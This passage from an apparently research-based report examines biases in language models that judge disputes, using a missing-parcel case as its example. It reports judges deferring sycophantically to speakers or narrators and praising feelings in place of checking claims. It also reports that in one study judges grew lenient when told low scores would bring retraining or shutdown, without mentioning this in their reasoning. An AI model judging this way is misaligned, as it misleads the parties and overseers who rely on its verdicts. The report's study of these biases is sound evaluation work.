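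It is less clear whether the speaker as such causes the shift. The size of the effect depends on whether the label suggests a person or an AI. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. After a model had answered a question correctly, they inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer and asked again. With no speaker named, the model switched to a wrong answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when it was only asked to double-check. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of the pressure therefore came from the repeated claim, and a bare label added nothing. Unlike in the paired test, the models had already given an answer, but the result is still a reason not to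 attribute every change of verdict to respect for a speaker.

### Problems with the Reddit result

The published version of *DialDefer* reports that the effect is two to five times larger on the Reddit conflicts than on the benchmarks. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it would matter a great deal for real disputes if confirmed.

The conflicts come from r/AmIOverreacting, where people post screenshots of a conversation and ask whether they are overreacting. The researchers rewrote each post in the third person and added a judgment about the other person in the conversation, such as "Speaker 1 is overreacting". They presented this judgment either as a statement or as the poster's claim.

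Rabbani and colleagues had no community verdict on the other person, so they inverted the top-voted reply about the poster. If the reply said that the poster was not overreacting, they counted the other person as overreacting. This was so in 250 of the 280 cases, and in the other 30 the reply said that the poster was overreacting. They acknowledge exceptions but say that the inversion holds in most cases. That seems optimistic. In one post they paraphrase, a father refuses to drive the poster to the airport because his relatives are visiting. Even if the poster is right to be hurt, the father's refusal is not an overreaction.

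When the judgment was attributed to the poster, every model became more accurate on judgments that match the reference verdict, but accuracy on judgments that contradict it fell sharply. On matching judgments, for instance, Gemma rose from 20% to 73% on the 30 cases and from 46% to 75% on the 250. One of the preprint's tables seems to show only improvement because it leaves out the contradicting judgments, which the full results include. In each cell below, the first figure is for statements and the second for the poster's claims.

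| Model | Matching judgments accepted (%) | Contradicting judgments rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 → 53.9 | 70.4 → 27.1 | 54.8 → 40.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 → 26.8 | 85.0 → 61.4 | 52.0 → 44.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 19.6 | 59.6 → 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 → 55.0 | 80.4 → 44.6 | 51.2 → 49.8 |

Overall accuracy therefore fell for all four models, by as much as 14 points. The claim that accuracy stays within two points is true of the average across subjects but not of these disputes.

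All four models also ended up below 50%, which is worse than chance, so the labels or the question may be flawed. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 73% of the poster's "wrong" judgments and only 54% of the "right" ones. The question is certainly ambiguous. Because the poster is a party to the quarrel, "Is Speaker 2 correct?" can also mean "Is Speaker 2 in the right?" In one answer quoted in the preprint, the speaker "is correct in feeling upset", which fits the second meaning. A model that reads the question this way and sides with the poster will answer yes whichever judgment the researchers have attributed to the poster.

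The control experiment by Rabbani and colleagues fits this explanation. When the other person made the judgment and the poster was its target, all four models became sceptical, with scores from −57 to −69. The researchers take this to confirm that the narrative determines which way framing shifts verdicts. But general deference to speakers should have raised agreement with both people. The results look more like narrator bias, a tendency to favour whoever tells the story. Averaging the two directions gives about +1 for GPT-4o, +2 for Qwen, +9 for Gemma and −19 for GPT-4o-mini. The Reddit data show that the form of the question can change a large share of verdicts, but not that deference is stronger in realistic disputes.

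### The reasons models gave

To find out why verdicts changed, Rabbani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,414 of them by the reasons the models had written. In 31% of the cases it could classify, the judging model cited the same flaw in both forms but reached opposite verdicts. For example, one model rejected the statement about archaeologists on the grounds that they also do research and analysis, but accepted the answer when judging the speaker, on the grounds that digging is a primary activity. In another 23%, the model wrote approvingly of somebody's feelings instead of checking the claim. This was much more common when models wrongly accepted a claim (27%) than when they wrongly rejected one (8%). In 8% of the classified cases, the model accepted a claim merely because a speaker had made it.

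These percentages are weak evidence about causes. The prompt put the verdict before the reasoning, so the models probably wrote their reasons after they had answered. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four models under study. The same shift towards agreement turned many wrong verdicts into right ones, but the sample contains only verdicts that went from right to wrong, so it isn't surprising that the reasons in it look incoherent.

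Sympathetic language can also be misleading, because a reply can be warmer in tone and still reach the same verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares replies to first-person and third-person versions of the same moral dispute, and measures only whether one reply assigns the person less fault for the act in question.

### Remedies

Rabbani and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Two changed only the prompt, either by telling the model to be honest or by relabelling the speakers as AI agents. The other two trained the model further, either to reproduce correct verdicts (*supervised fine-tuning*) or to prefer them to incorrect ones (*direct preference optimisation*). The table gives the model's accuracy on speakers and the share of speakers it judged correct, which should be close to 50%.

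| Remedy | Accuracy, nine benchmarks (%) | Called correct, nine benchmarks (%) | Accuracy, Reddit (%) | Called correct, Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| "Be honest" prompt | 60 | 48 | 49 | 53 |
| AI labels | 59 | 55 | 56 | 49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81 | 50 | 50 | 88 |
| Preference optimisation | 77 | 57 | 49 | 90 |

The honesty prompt cut the average DDS on the nine benchmarks from 30 to 4 without making the model any more accurate. The model rejected more incorrect speakers (62%, up from 50%) but accepted fewer correct ones (57%, down from 71%). On medical questions it overcorrected badly and rejected more than half of the correct speakers. A prompt like this shifts the model's criterion for accepting a speaker, which helps only if the original criterion was wrong.

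Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. But on the Reddit conflicts, the model agreed with the poster 88% of the time, whether or not the judgment matched the reference. Its benchmark results may also partly reflect superficial cues. In the preprint's HaluEval example, the right answer is just a year and the wrong one is a full sentence, so a model could learn to tell them apart without knowing any history.

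The DDS figures for the fine-tuned models are hard to interpret because they compare the fine-tuned model's verdicts on speakers with the original model's verdicts on statements. On the stereotype benchmark, the fine-tuned model got every case right and still scored +22. On HaluEval, it was right 98% of the time and scored −19, which Rabbani and colleagues count as over-correction into scepticism, even though the model called 51% of the speakers correct. They acknowledge that a fair test would apply each remedy to both forms of the question.

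In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) improved models' verdicts on causal claims without retraining the models. This suggests that much of the failure came from how the models answered under pressure rather than from missing knowledge.

### Rebuttals and side-by-side comparison

A judge's willingness to agree also depends on how it receives the second party's account. On average, the eight models that Kim and Khashabi tested accepted a user's fully reasoned rebuttal 56.1% of the time, but chose the same answer 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. The rebuttal's tone made a larger difference. Among rebuttals that gave no reasons, insisting that "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time, while formally asking the model to assess the answer C succeeded 24.1% of the time.

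Kim and Khashabi also measured whether these changes were improvements, by subtracting how often models abandoned a right answer from how often they abandoned a wrong one. Side-by-side comparison scored highest, at 24.6 points, compared with 21.1 for the full rebuttal and 17.1 for bare insistence. These scores differ much less than how often models switched answers. For the parcel dispute, this suggests collecting both accounts first and presenting them together in a fresh prompt, so that neither party appears to be correcting the judge.

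### Telling the judge what is at stake

A shop might also tell its model that the driver will lose their job if the customer wins. The driver's job has no bearing on where the parcel went, so it shouldn't affect the finding. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with three open-weight judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The judges rated 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added a note that models with low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would reach millions of users.

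On average, all three notes made all three judges more lenient, including the note about wider deployment, which ought to call for more caution. The largest drop came under that note, where the share of one set of borderline responses that the distilled model called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of the model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the stakes, so someone reading the reasoning would not have noticed the influence.

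The typical effect is small, however, and perhaps smaller than reported. The paper's summary gives average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but its full results for the same two safety benchmarks work out to between 0.3 and 2.6. The judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, note and material, stricter in 16, and didn't change in 10, which Gupta and colleagues count as lenient. They also didn't test an irrelevant note of similar length as a control. Three quite different notes pushed the judges in the same direction, so the extra text itself may explain some of the shift.

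Even relevant context can make a judge more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models decide whether a scenario broke a rule, showing the rule either alone or within a full set of rules. The models were more lenient when they saw the full set, and verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model. A shop that tests its refund rule alone may therefore see different verdicts once it adds the rest of its policy.

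### Evidence from current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the paired test or the stakes experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which studied how seven or more models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, respond to pressure from a user. On hard puzzles, the models gave in during 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. Letting them reason at length removed most of the problem because they could then solve more of the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 70% to solving all of them, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24% to 98%.

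If judging a speaker works in the same way, current models should be much harder to sway on claims they can check, such as whether a delivery log contradicts a timestamp. They can check less in personal conflicts. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed users' personal choices less often (25%, down from 44%), but GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of them. Some recent models may also not stay in the role of an outsider. In preliminary tests for *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, GPT-5 sometimes responded to a dispute written entirely in the third person as though the events had happened to the user.

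## How naming the parties changes the verdict

A shop's model might read a chat log that attributes a complaint about a missing parcel to "Me", to "AI shopping assistant" or to a named person with a foreign address. "Me" marks the customer as the one telling the story, "AI shopping assistant" identifies the kind of speaker, and a name or address may suggest the customer's status or group. Any of these labels can cause attribution bias, in which the verdict changes depending on who is recorded as making a claim, but the effects differ greatly in size.

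### Calling one party "Me"

Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tested how labelling one party as the narrator affects a model's verdict. They took discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me" in the speaker labels and answer options, leaving the messages unchanged. Four models then answered three questions: whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. In half of the tests, the researchers hid the final message, which contained the attack, so the models had to judge from the earlier messages.

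Crowd workers had labelled the attacks, but nobody had labelled who was to blame, so the researchers counted the attacker as the right answer to the third question. That is debatable, because another editor may have provoked the attack, but it matters little for an invariance test because what the editors wrote was the same in every version. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the models.

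| Question | Attack | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another editor is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame? | Shown | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Who is to blame? | Hidden | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 |
| Who made the attack? | Shown | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Who made the attack? | Hidden | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Was there an attack? | Shown | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Was there an attack? | Hidden | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 |

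The models blamed the attacker less often when the attacker was named "Me", and the drop was slightly larger when the attack was hidden. Blame for the attacker still fell from 67.7% to 57.7% among conversations in which a model had correctly said that there was an attack, so the drop wasn't caused by models overlooking it.

The averages hide a large difference between models. With the attack shown, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, blamed the attacker 62.4% of the time when the attacker had a username and 42.8% when the attacker was called "Me". With the attack hidden, the figures were 46.5% and 24.9%, the second well below the 36.1% expected from random guessing. The figures for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini barely changed, falling from 77.9% to 75.8% with the attack shown and from 51.6% to 50.6% with it hidden. It blamed an innocent "Me" more often than Llama did (13.8% against 9.9% with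 the attack shown), but Llama's figure is lower partly because it tended not to blame "Me", guilty or not.

Farzi and colleagues also report a corruption rate, the share of right verdicts that became wrong once the attacker was "Me". For blame, it was 26.8% with the attack shown and 40.6% with it hidden. These rates overstate the label's effect, and the averages in the table are a better guide. Losing 26.8% of the right verdicts would have lowered the score from 66.7% to about 49%, but it fell only to 58.5%, so many wrong verdicts must have become right. Some of the changes are random variation between runs. On the question of whether there was an attack, 17.1% of the right answers became wrong with the attack hidden, although the share of right answers hardly changed.

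Making an innocent editor "Me" seemed to improve the verdicts, but most of that gain comes from elimination. In a conversation between two people, a judge that avoids blaming "Me" can only blame the attacker. Ruling out one person helps less when there are more people to choose from. A judge that guesses among $n$ speakers is right $1/n$ of the time, and one that guesses among everybody except an innocent narrator is right $1/(n-1)$ of the time, so the gain is

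$$\frac{1}{n-1} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}$$

For a guesser, this gain is 50 percentage points with two speakers, 17 with three and 3 with six. The models were not guessing, so their gains were smaller, but they shrank similarly as the number of speakers grew. For identifying who made the attack, the gain fell from 13.1 points with two speakers to −0.7 with six when the attack was shown, and from 16.2 to 1.1 when it was hidden.

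When the two speakers in a dispute are a customer and a courier, a shop could easily mistake a judge's bias towards whoever complains for good judgment. If nearly all the customers who complain are honest, a judge with this bias will score well, and most of its errors will hurt couriers who did deliver the parcel.

Part of the effect may come from the wording of the answer, since a model that replies "Me" when asked who made a personal attack is literally accusing itself. The effect did not appear with the yes-or-no question, where "Me" was not an option. Labelling the narrator "the person reporting this" would help separate reluctance to blame a narrator from reluctance to write "Me".

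Two other studies weakly suggest the same tendency. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's reading of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, but the difference could well be due to chance. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) gave six models a puzzle story and asked which characters had taken part in the events. No model picked the narrator in any of the 30 runs, although the author counted the narrator as a participant and some models mentioned the narrator's role in their explanations. One model called the narrator an "innocent tool being exploited". Because this result comes from only one story, it could have a cause other than the first-person narration.

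### Hearing each side alone

Narrating a dispute normally gives a party much more influence than being labelled "Me" does, because the narrator chooses which facts to tell. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge the same conflict when each side tells it. The study took Reddit posts whose posters the community had cleared of blame and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other person's point of view, producing 1,591 pairs of stories. Eleven models judged each story separately, deciding whether its narrator was at fault.

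On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy and argue that people, whatever their values, would support only one side of such a conflict.

The argument is only partly convincing, because the two stories contain different evidence. Suppose the customer writes that they were at home all day and nobody rang, while the courier writes that they left the parcel at the door and photographed it. A model that reads only one account can reasonably find for the person who wrote it. The two verdicts would conflict, but each may be the best one available on the evidence given. A biased label, by contrast, changes the verdict even when the evidence is the same. Neutral names can remove a biased label, but only the other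 side's account can fix a one-sided record.

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short project from early 2026, Alexis Wang found that 52% of the flipped stories had unintentionally lost important details. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate at which models cleared both narrators by 13 points, though it remained substantial. Reasoning seemed to help. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, cleared both narrators in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

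The 48% also doesn't establish favouritism. A model that clears 69% of narrators at random would clear both narrators in $0.69^2$, or about 48%, of pairs. Every question was about the narrator, so a judge that favours narrators could get the same score as one that rarely blames anybody. Asking about the other person in the same story would show which kind of judge the model is.

Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person to test how much the first person contributes. The rate at which the models cleared both parties went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that the effect came mostly from the content of the accounts or from general leniency, and little from the word "I".

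Newer models are even less sensitive to whether a dispute is told in the first or third person. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* compared first-person and third-person versions of Reddit posts in which the top comment had blamed the poster. A comparison scored 1 if the third-person version drew more blame for the poster, 0 if it drew less and ½ if there was no difference, so an average of 0.50 means no overall tilt toward either version. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Opposite shifts in different disputes could cancel out in these averages.

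Christian and Mazor found that moving the label "my side" had an enormous effect on GPT-4.1. Their result probably differs from these because their model saw both parties' full accounts, and only the label showed which party was the user. When a model sees only one account, the choice of facts and the sympathy in the telling remain after the pronouns are removed. The studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have run the "my side" test on the models that scored close to 0.50.

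Asking a model to be tactful can bring the bias back. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* reports that when Claude Sonnet 5 was told to engage more receptively with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models judged the dispute first and then used a separate tool to rewrite the reply, their replies became much more receptive but the scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A shop that wants polite refusals should therefore have its model decide the claim before it works on the wording.

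The verdict also depends on whether the prompt asks for one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B recent Reddit conflicts. The models put the fault solely on the narrator in 38.2% of cases when instructed to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when given no instructions. Without instructions, they often gave support and practical advice instead, and they reached no verdict in 21% of the unedited conflicts.

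Narrators can also damage their own case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe a man who questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the conflicts, that kind of self-defence increased sole blame for the narrator by 1.9 points. Admitting that most people thought the narrator had overreacted increased it by 4.3 points. That increase is easier to justify, because other people's opinions are at least some evidence.

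### Humans, AI systems and named models

Rabbani and colleagues repeated their comparison of statements and speakers, this time varying the speaker's label, to test whether models respond to the kind of speaker. They used GPT-4o-mini and the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the Dialogic Deference Score (DDS) for each label applied to the person or system whose answer GPT-4o-mini judged.

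| Label | Change in DDS | Resulting DDS |
|---|---|---|
| "Speaker 2" | – | 28.0 |
| "User" | +1.5 | 29.5 |
| Letters or personal names | −5.2 to +2.4 | 22.8 to 30.4 |
| "GPT-4o" | −5.8 | 22.2 |
| "Llama" | −11.5 | 16.5 |
| "LLM" | −16.2 | 11.8 |

Names that suggested gender, such as John and Jane, or ethnicity, such as John and Soroush, made little difference, at least when the question was about an ordinary fact. The gap between "User" and "LLM" was much larger, at 17.7 points.

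GPT-4o-mini accepted an answer from an "LLM" more readily than the same answer as a bare statement, though by a smaller margin than for a "User". The same is true of the answers labelled "GPT-4o" and "Llama". *DialDefer* describes the gap between "User" and "LLM" as a swing from deference to scepticism, and says the "GPT-4o" and "Llama" answers also met scepticism, but the "LLM" score of about +12 is still positive.

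The DDS is twice the change in how often a model says "correct", so the practical effect is smaller than it looks from the scores. A drop of 16.2 means GPT-4o-mini accepted about 8 percentage points fewer answers. The baseline of 28.0 matches the researchers' first study, in which GPT-4o-mini called 54% of speakers correct when half were. With the "LLM" label, the figure would be about 46%, as far below 50% as 54% is above it.

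Rabbani and colleagues conclude that models treat disagreement with humans as worse than disagreement with AI, but the scores could have another explanation. The label "User" produced nearly the same scores as "Speaker 2", while labels that identified an AI system changed them a lot. GPT-4o-mini may have learned from its training text that language models often make things up, which would be a good reason to trust them less on questions about misconceptions. Trusting "GPT-4o" more than "Llama" could have a similar basis. In this test, the labels didn't indicate which answers were correct, since half of the answers under every label were correct, but the judge had no way to detect this.

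An AI label seems to matter much less when models judge opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, including one that gave no source and others that attributed it to a person, a person from a particular country, a language model or one of the four models by name. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered average agreement by less than one point out of 100 for three of the models and raised it by 0.6 points for o3-mini.

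### Nationality

The label "a person from China" had a much larger effect in the same study. It lowered all four models' agreement across the whole set of statements. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points. On international relations, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

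Individual cases show the effect more clearly than the averages. DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that the statement went against the One-China principle, which a Chinese person would be expected to support. Grok 2 showed a similar pattern with an American source. It scored a proposal for universal public healthcare at 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

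The models seem to assume that people share their government's position and to mark a statement down for departing from it, which Germani and Spitale argue is not hostility towards a nationality. That may explain the drop, but it is a poor way to weigh evidence, because a claim usually gains credibility when it goes against what its speaker would be expected to say. If the courier's own driver writes that the parcel went to the wrong house, the shop has more reason to believe it than if the customer had written it. A judge that marked the driver down for saying something unusual for a driver would discount some of the best evidence in the record.

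The results don't transfer directly to disputes because the models rated single opinions, with no opposing party and no evidence to check. All four models also date from 2024 or early 2025. The effect varied by topic. Environmental questions showed no visible anti-Chinese effect, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements credited to Chinese people. Testing only one topic could therefore miss the bias or exaggerate it.

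### A judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It could affect a dispute if one party is an AI system built on the same model as the judge, or if a customer used that model to draft a complaint. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which language models systematically preferred their own outputs to those of other models.

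Germani and Spitale found a weaker and less consistent pattern. With no source given, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with other models' statements. Grok 2 did the opposite on healthcare, with 89.8% agreement for its own statements and at least 94.2% for other models'. Telling a model that it had written a statement, truthfully or not, lowered average agreement for every model except o3-mini. But on the origin of COVID-19, Mistral agreed more with statements when told they were its own (98.3%) than when they were attributed to another model (about 95%).

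The label and the text can therefore have opposite effects, and hiding the label doesn't remove a preference for the text. That preference isn't necessarily a bias, either. If a model picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, and that answer is the better choice in 65% by a sound reference, only the difference of five percentage points needs explaining. Agreement ratings for opinions have no such reference, so Germani and Spitale's data can't show whether Mistral overrated its own statements or wrote what it agreed with.

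Researchers deal with the risk in different ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit their Reddit stories and then did not use it as a judge. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o wrote the flipped stories and was also one of the eleven models that judged them. A shop can avoid the most obvious form of the problem by using different models to write a party's submission and to judge it.

### When identity is evidence

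Who the parties are is sometimes relevant. Suppose that 5% of missing-parcel claims are false, so the odds that a customer is honest are 19 to 1. The courier has a blurry photograph of a kind that is three times as likely to exist if the delivery was correct. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the photograph} = 19 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 6.3$$

which is an 86% chance that the customer is honest. Now suppose that the customer has made fraudulent claims before, and that half of all claims by such customers are false. The odds start at 1 and end at ⅓, which is a 25% chance. The same photograph supports opposite verdicts, and a judge that ignored the record of fraud would be making a mistake.

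Belonging to a group rarely justifies a change that large. If 6% of claims from the customer's neighbourhood are false, compared with 5% overall, the chance that the customer is honest falls from 86% to 84%. A verdict that changes because of the address alone is therefore statistically unjustified. Using the address at all is also open to the objection that it unfairly penalises an honest customer for what the neighbours did. A shop may exclude such information even where it has some predictive value, as courts exclude some relevant evidence.

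Expertise counts when it concerns the disputed point and the judge can't check the expert's reasoning. An electrician's opinion is good evidence about why a kettle failed, but weak evidence about whether it was delivered. Models seem to give an expert's title too much weight. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models often abandoned right answers they had reached on their own for wrong ones attributed to expert professors.

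Even the label "Me" could be informative, because people who bring a dispute to a judge may be in the right more often than not, and on Reddit the verdict usually favours the poster. But this base rate isn't evidence about the particular case. In the experiment by Farzi and colleagues, every editor took a turn as "Me", so the label couldn't help to identify the attacker.

The source of the information also matters. A customer who claims to be a trusted member with a spotless history is still a party to the dispute, so the shop's account database is a better source. A tester should check that adding a confirmed case of fraud to the record can change the verdict and that changing the customer's surname doesn't.

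### Anonymising the parties

The simplest remedy is to replace names with neutral labels such as "Party A" and "Party B". This takes almost no effort and removes nationality, brand names and "Me" from the speaker labels. Letters are not perfectly neutral, since Rabbani and colleagues found small shifts between different abstract labels, so assigning them at random is safer.

Replacing labels is safer than rewriting the text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash retell Reddit conflicts in the third person, and 27.3% of the verdicts changed. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5%, which is within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency. The third person was probably not the main cause, because a rewrite that kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon changed 21.3%. The researchers also adapted the question to each format, which may account for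 some of the changes. Two people checked a sample of 100 edited stories of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, so a rewrite can look faithful and still change the verdict.

Under both rewrites, the models blamed one person less often and blamed everybody or nobody more often. That might be an improvement if the forum's language had pushed them towards finding a culprit, but there is no way to tell without a reference verdict. A shop that has a model paraphrase complaints risks losing a detail or a tone that matters, so it would do better to swap names and account numbers automatically and leave the rest of each message unchanged.

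Anonymising also can't remove a point of view. Before running their Reddit experiment, Rabbani and colleagues had a model replace every "I" and "my" with a speaker label and told it to keep all the facts and emotional content. Attributing a judgment to the poster still made the models more likely to accept it, while attributing one to the other person made them less likely to. This may be because the story still contained the facts and feelings the poster had chosen to include. In the parcel case, the courier's delivery log would do far more to correct a one-sided complaint than deleting the customer's name.

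Messages may reveal who the parties are even if their labels are changed or removed. A complaint that mentions "my flat" and "your driver" identifies the customer, and a judge may respond to the style of its own writing. Using a judge from a different developer should make this response to style less likely, though that judge could have other preferences.

The last drawback of anonymising is the loss of relevant facts. The shop can limit this by adding those facts back without the name, for example by describing Party A as a customer with two earlier claims, both confirmed as genuine. It could also ask the model for a verdict on the delivery evidence alone, then show it the account history and ask whether the verdict should change. Anyone reviewing the case could then see how much the history affected the verdict.

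Where the labels have to stay, the shop can run the case twice with the labels exchanged. If the verdict changes when "Me" is the courier instead of the customer, and the messages are otherwise the same, the label may have decided the case. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the shop should also repeat each version a few times. If the difference persists, the case should go to a person. This check works only for labels that ought to be irrelevant, because exchanging something relevant, such as the two parties' fraud records, should often change the verdict.

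## Order and length of the parties' submissions

*Position bias* is a change of verdict caused by the order in which the parties' material appears. Relabelling a shop's customer and courier as "Party A" and "Party B" doesn't prevent it, because one account must still come before the other. A judge might favour the account it reads first, the party who speaks last, or the verdict that the question lists first, as in "Refund or no refund?". These tendencies can add up or cancel out, so a tester who reverses everything at once won't know which one to fix.

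The order of submissions carries information when the parties are replying to each other. Suppose a customer writes that nobody rang the bell, and the courier replies with a doorbell recording. If the customer then has a chance to respond and says nothing about the recording, that counts against them. Printing the courier's reply first would hide this. But if the customer and the courier each fill in a form without seeing the other's, the order in which the shop's software prints the forms can't be evidence about where the parcel went.

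### The swap test

For independent submissions, the shop can use a swap test:

1. Ask for a verdict with the customer's account first.
2. Ask again in a fresh prompt, with the courier's account first and everything else the same.
3. If both verdicts favour the same party, keep that verdict.
4. If they differ, treat the dispute as a tie or escalate it.

Declaring a tie when a model's verdict changes with the order of the submissions isn't always neutral. In a refund dispute between a customer and a courier, if the courier has the burden of proof, every tie becomes a refund, so a model with unstable verdicts would systematically help customers.

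Suppose the judge decides 100 disputes, each with one right answer, and 30 verdicts flip when the order changes. In each of those 30, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong. If the judge is right on $c$ of the other 70 disputes, its accuracy averaged over the two orders is

$$\frac{2c + 30}{200}$$

Even if all 70 stable verdicts are right, the judge averages only 85% across the two orders. A judge that flips a share $f$ of its verdicts can't average more than $1 - f/2$. It can score higher in one of the orders, so a test in one order could miss the problem. If it favours the first account and the customer is right in all 30 disputes where the verdict flips, it could score 100% with the customer first and 70% with the courier first.

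A verdict that stays the same when the order changes can still be wrong. If the judge is right on 49 of the 70 stable disputes, its average accuracy across all the disputes is 64%, and 30% of the verdicts that the shop keeps are wrong.

### Order effects in older and newer models

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers described position bias in model judges in 2023 and that later work found it strongest when the two answers were close in quality. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges changed 25% to 50% of their verdicts after the two answers swapped places.

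Their own tests show how much this now depends on the model. They gave 17 judges each pair in both orders, three to five times, on MT-bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The last column is calculated from the JudgeBench results using the formula above.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-bench (%) | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench (%) | Highest possible average accuracy, JudgeBench (%) |
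|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 91 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 | 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 81 |

GPT-4o-mini matched the JudgeBench answer key on only 68% of pairs, so it was probably also wrong on many pairs where its verdict did not change with the order. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the same prompts, so nearly all of its changes in verdict came from the order.

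How much order affects a model's verdicts can depend on the material. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a machine learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, despite its excellent results in the table. Its reasons identified the flaw in 92% of the correct choices that the researchers checked, so it wasn't merely guessing. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second item. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and it picked the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs, and its preference was much weaker.

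In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran the test closest to a real dispute. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups decided who should win. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials that paired the strongest advocate with the weakest, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of those trials, depending on the judge.

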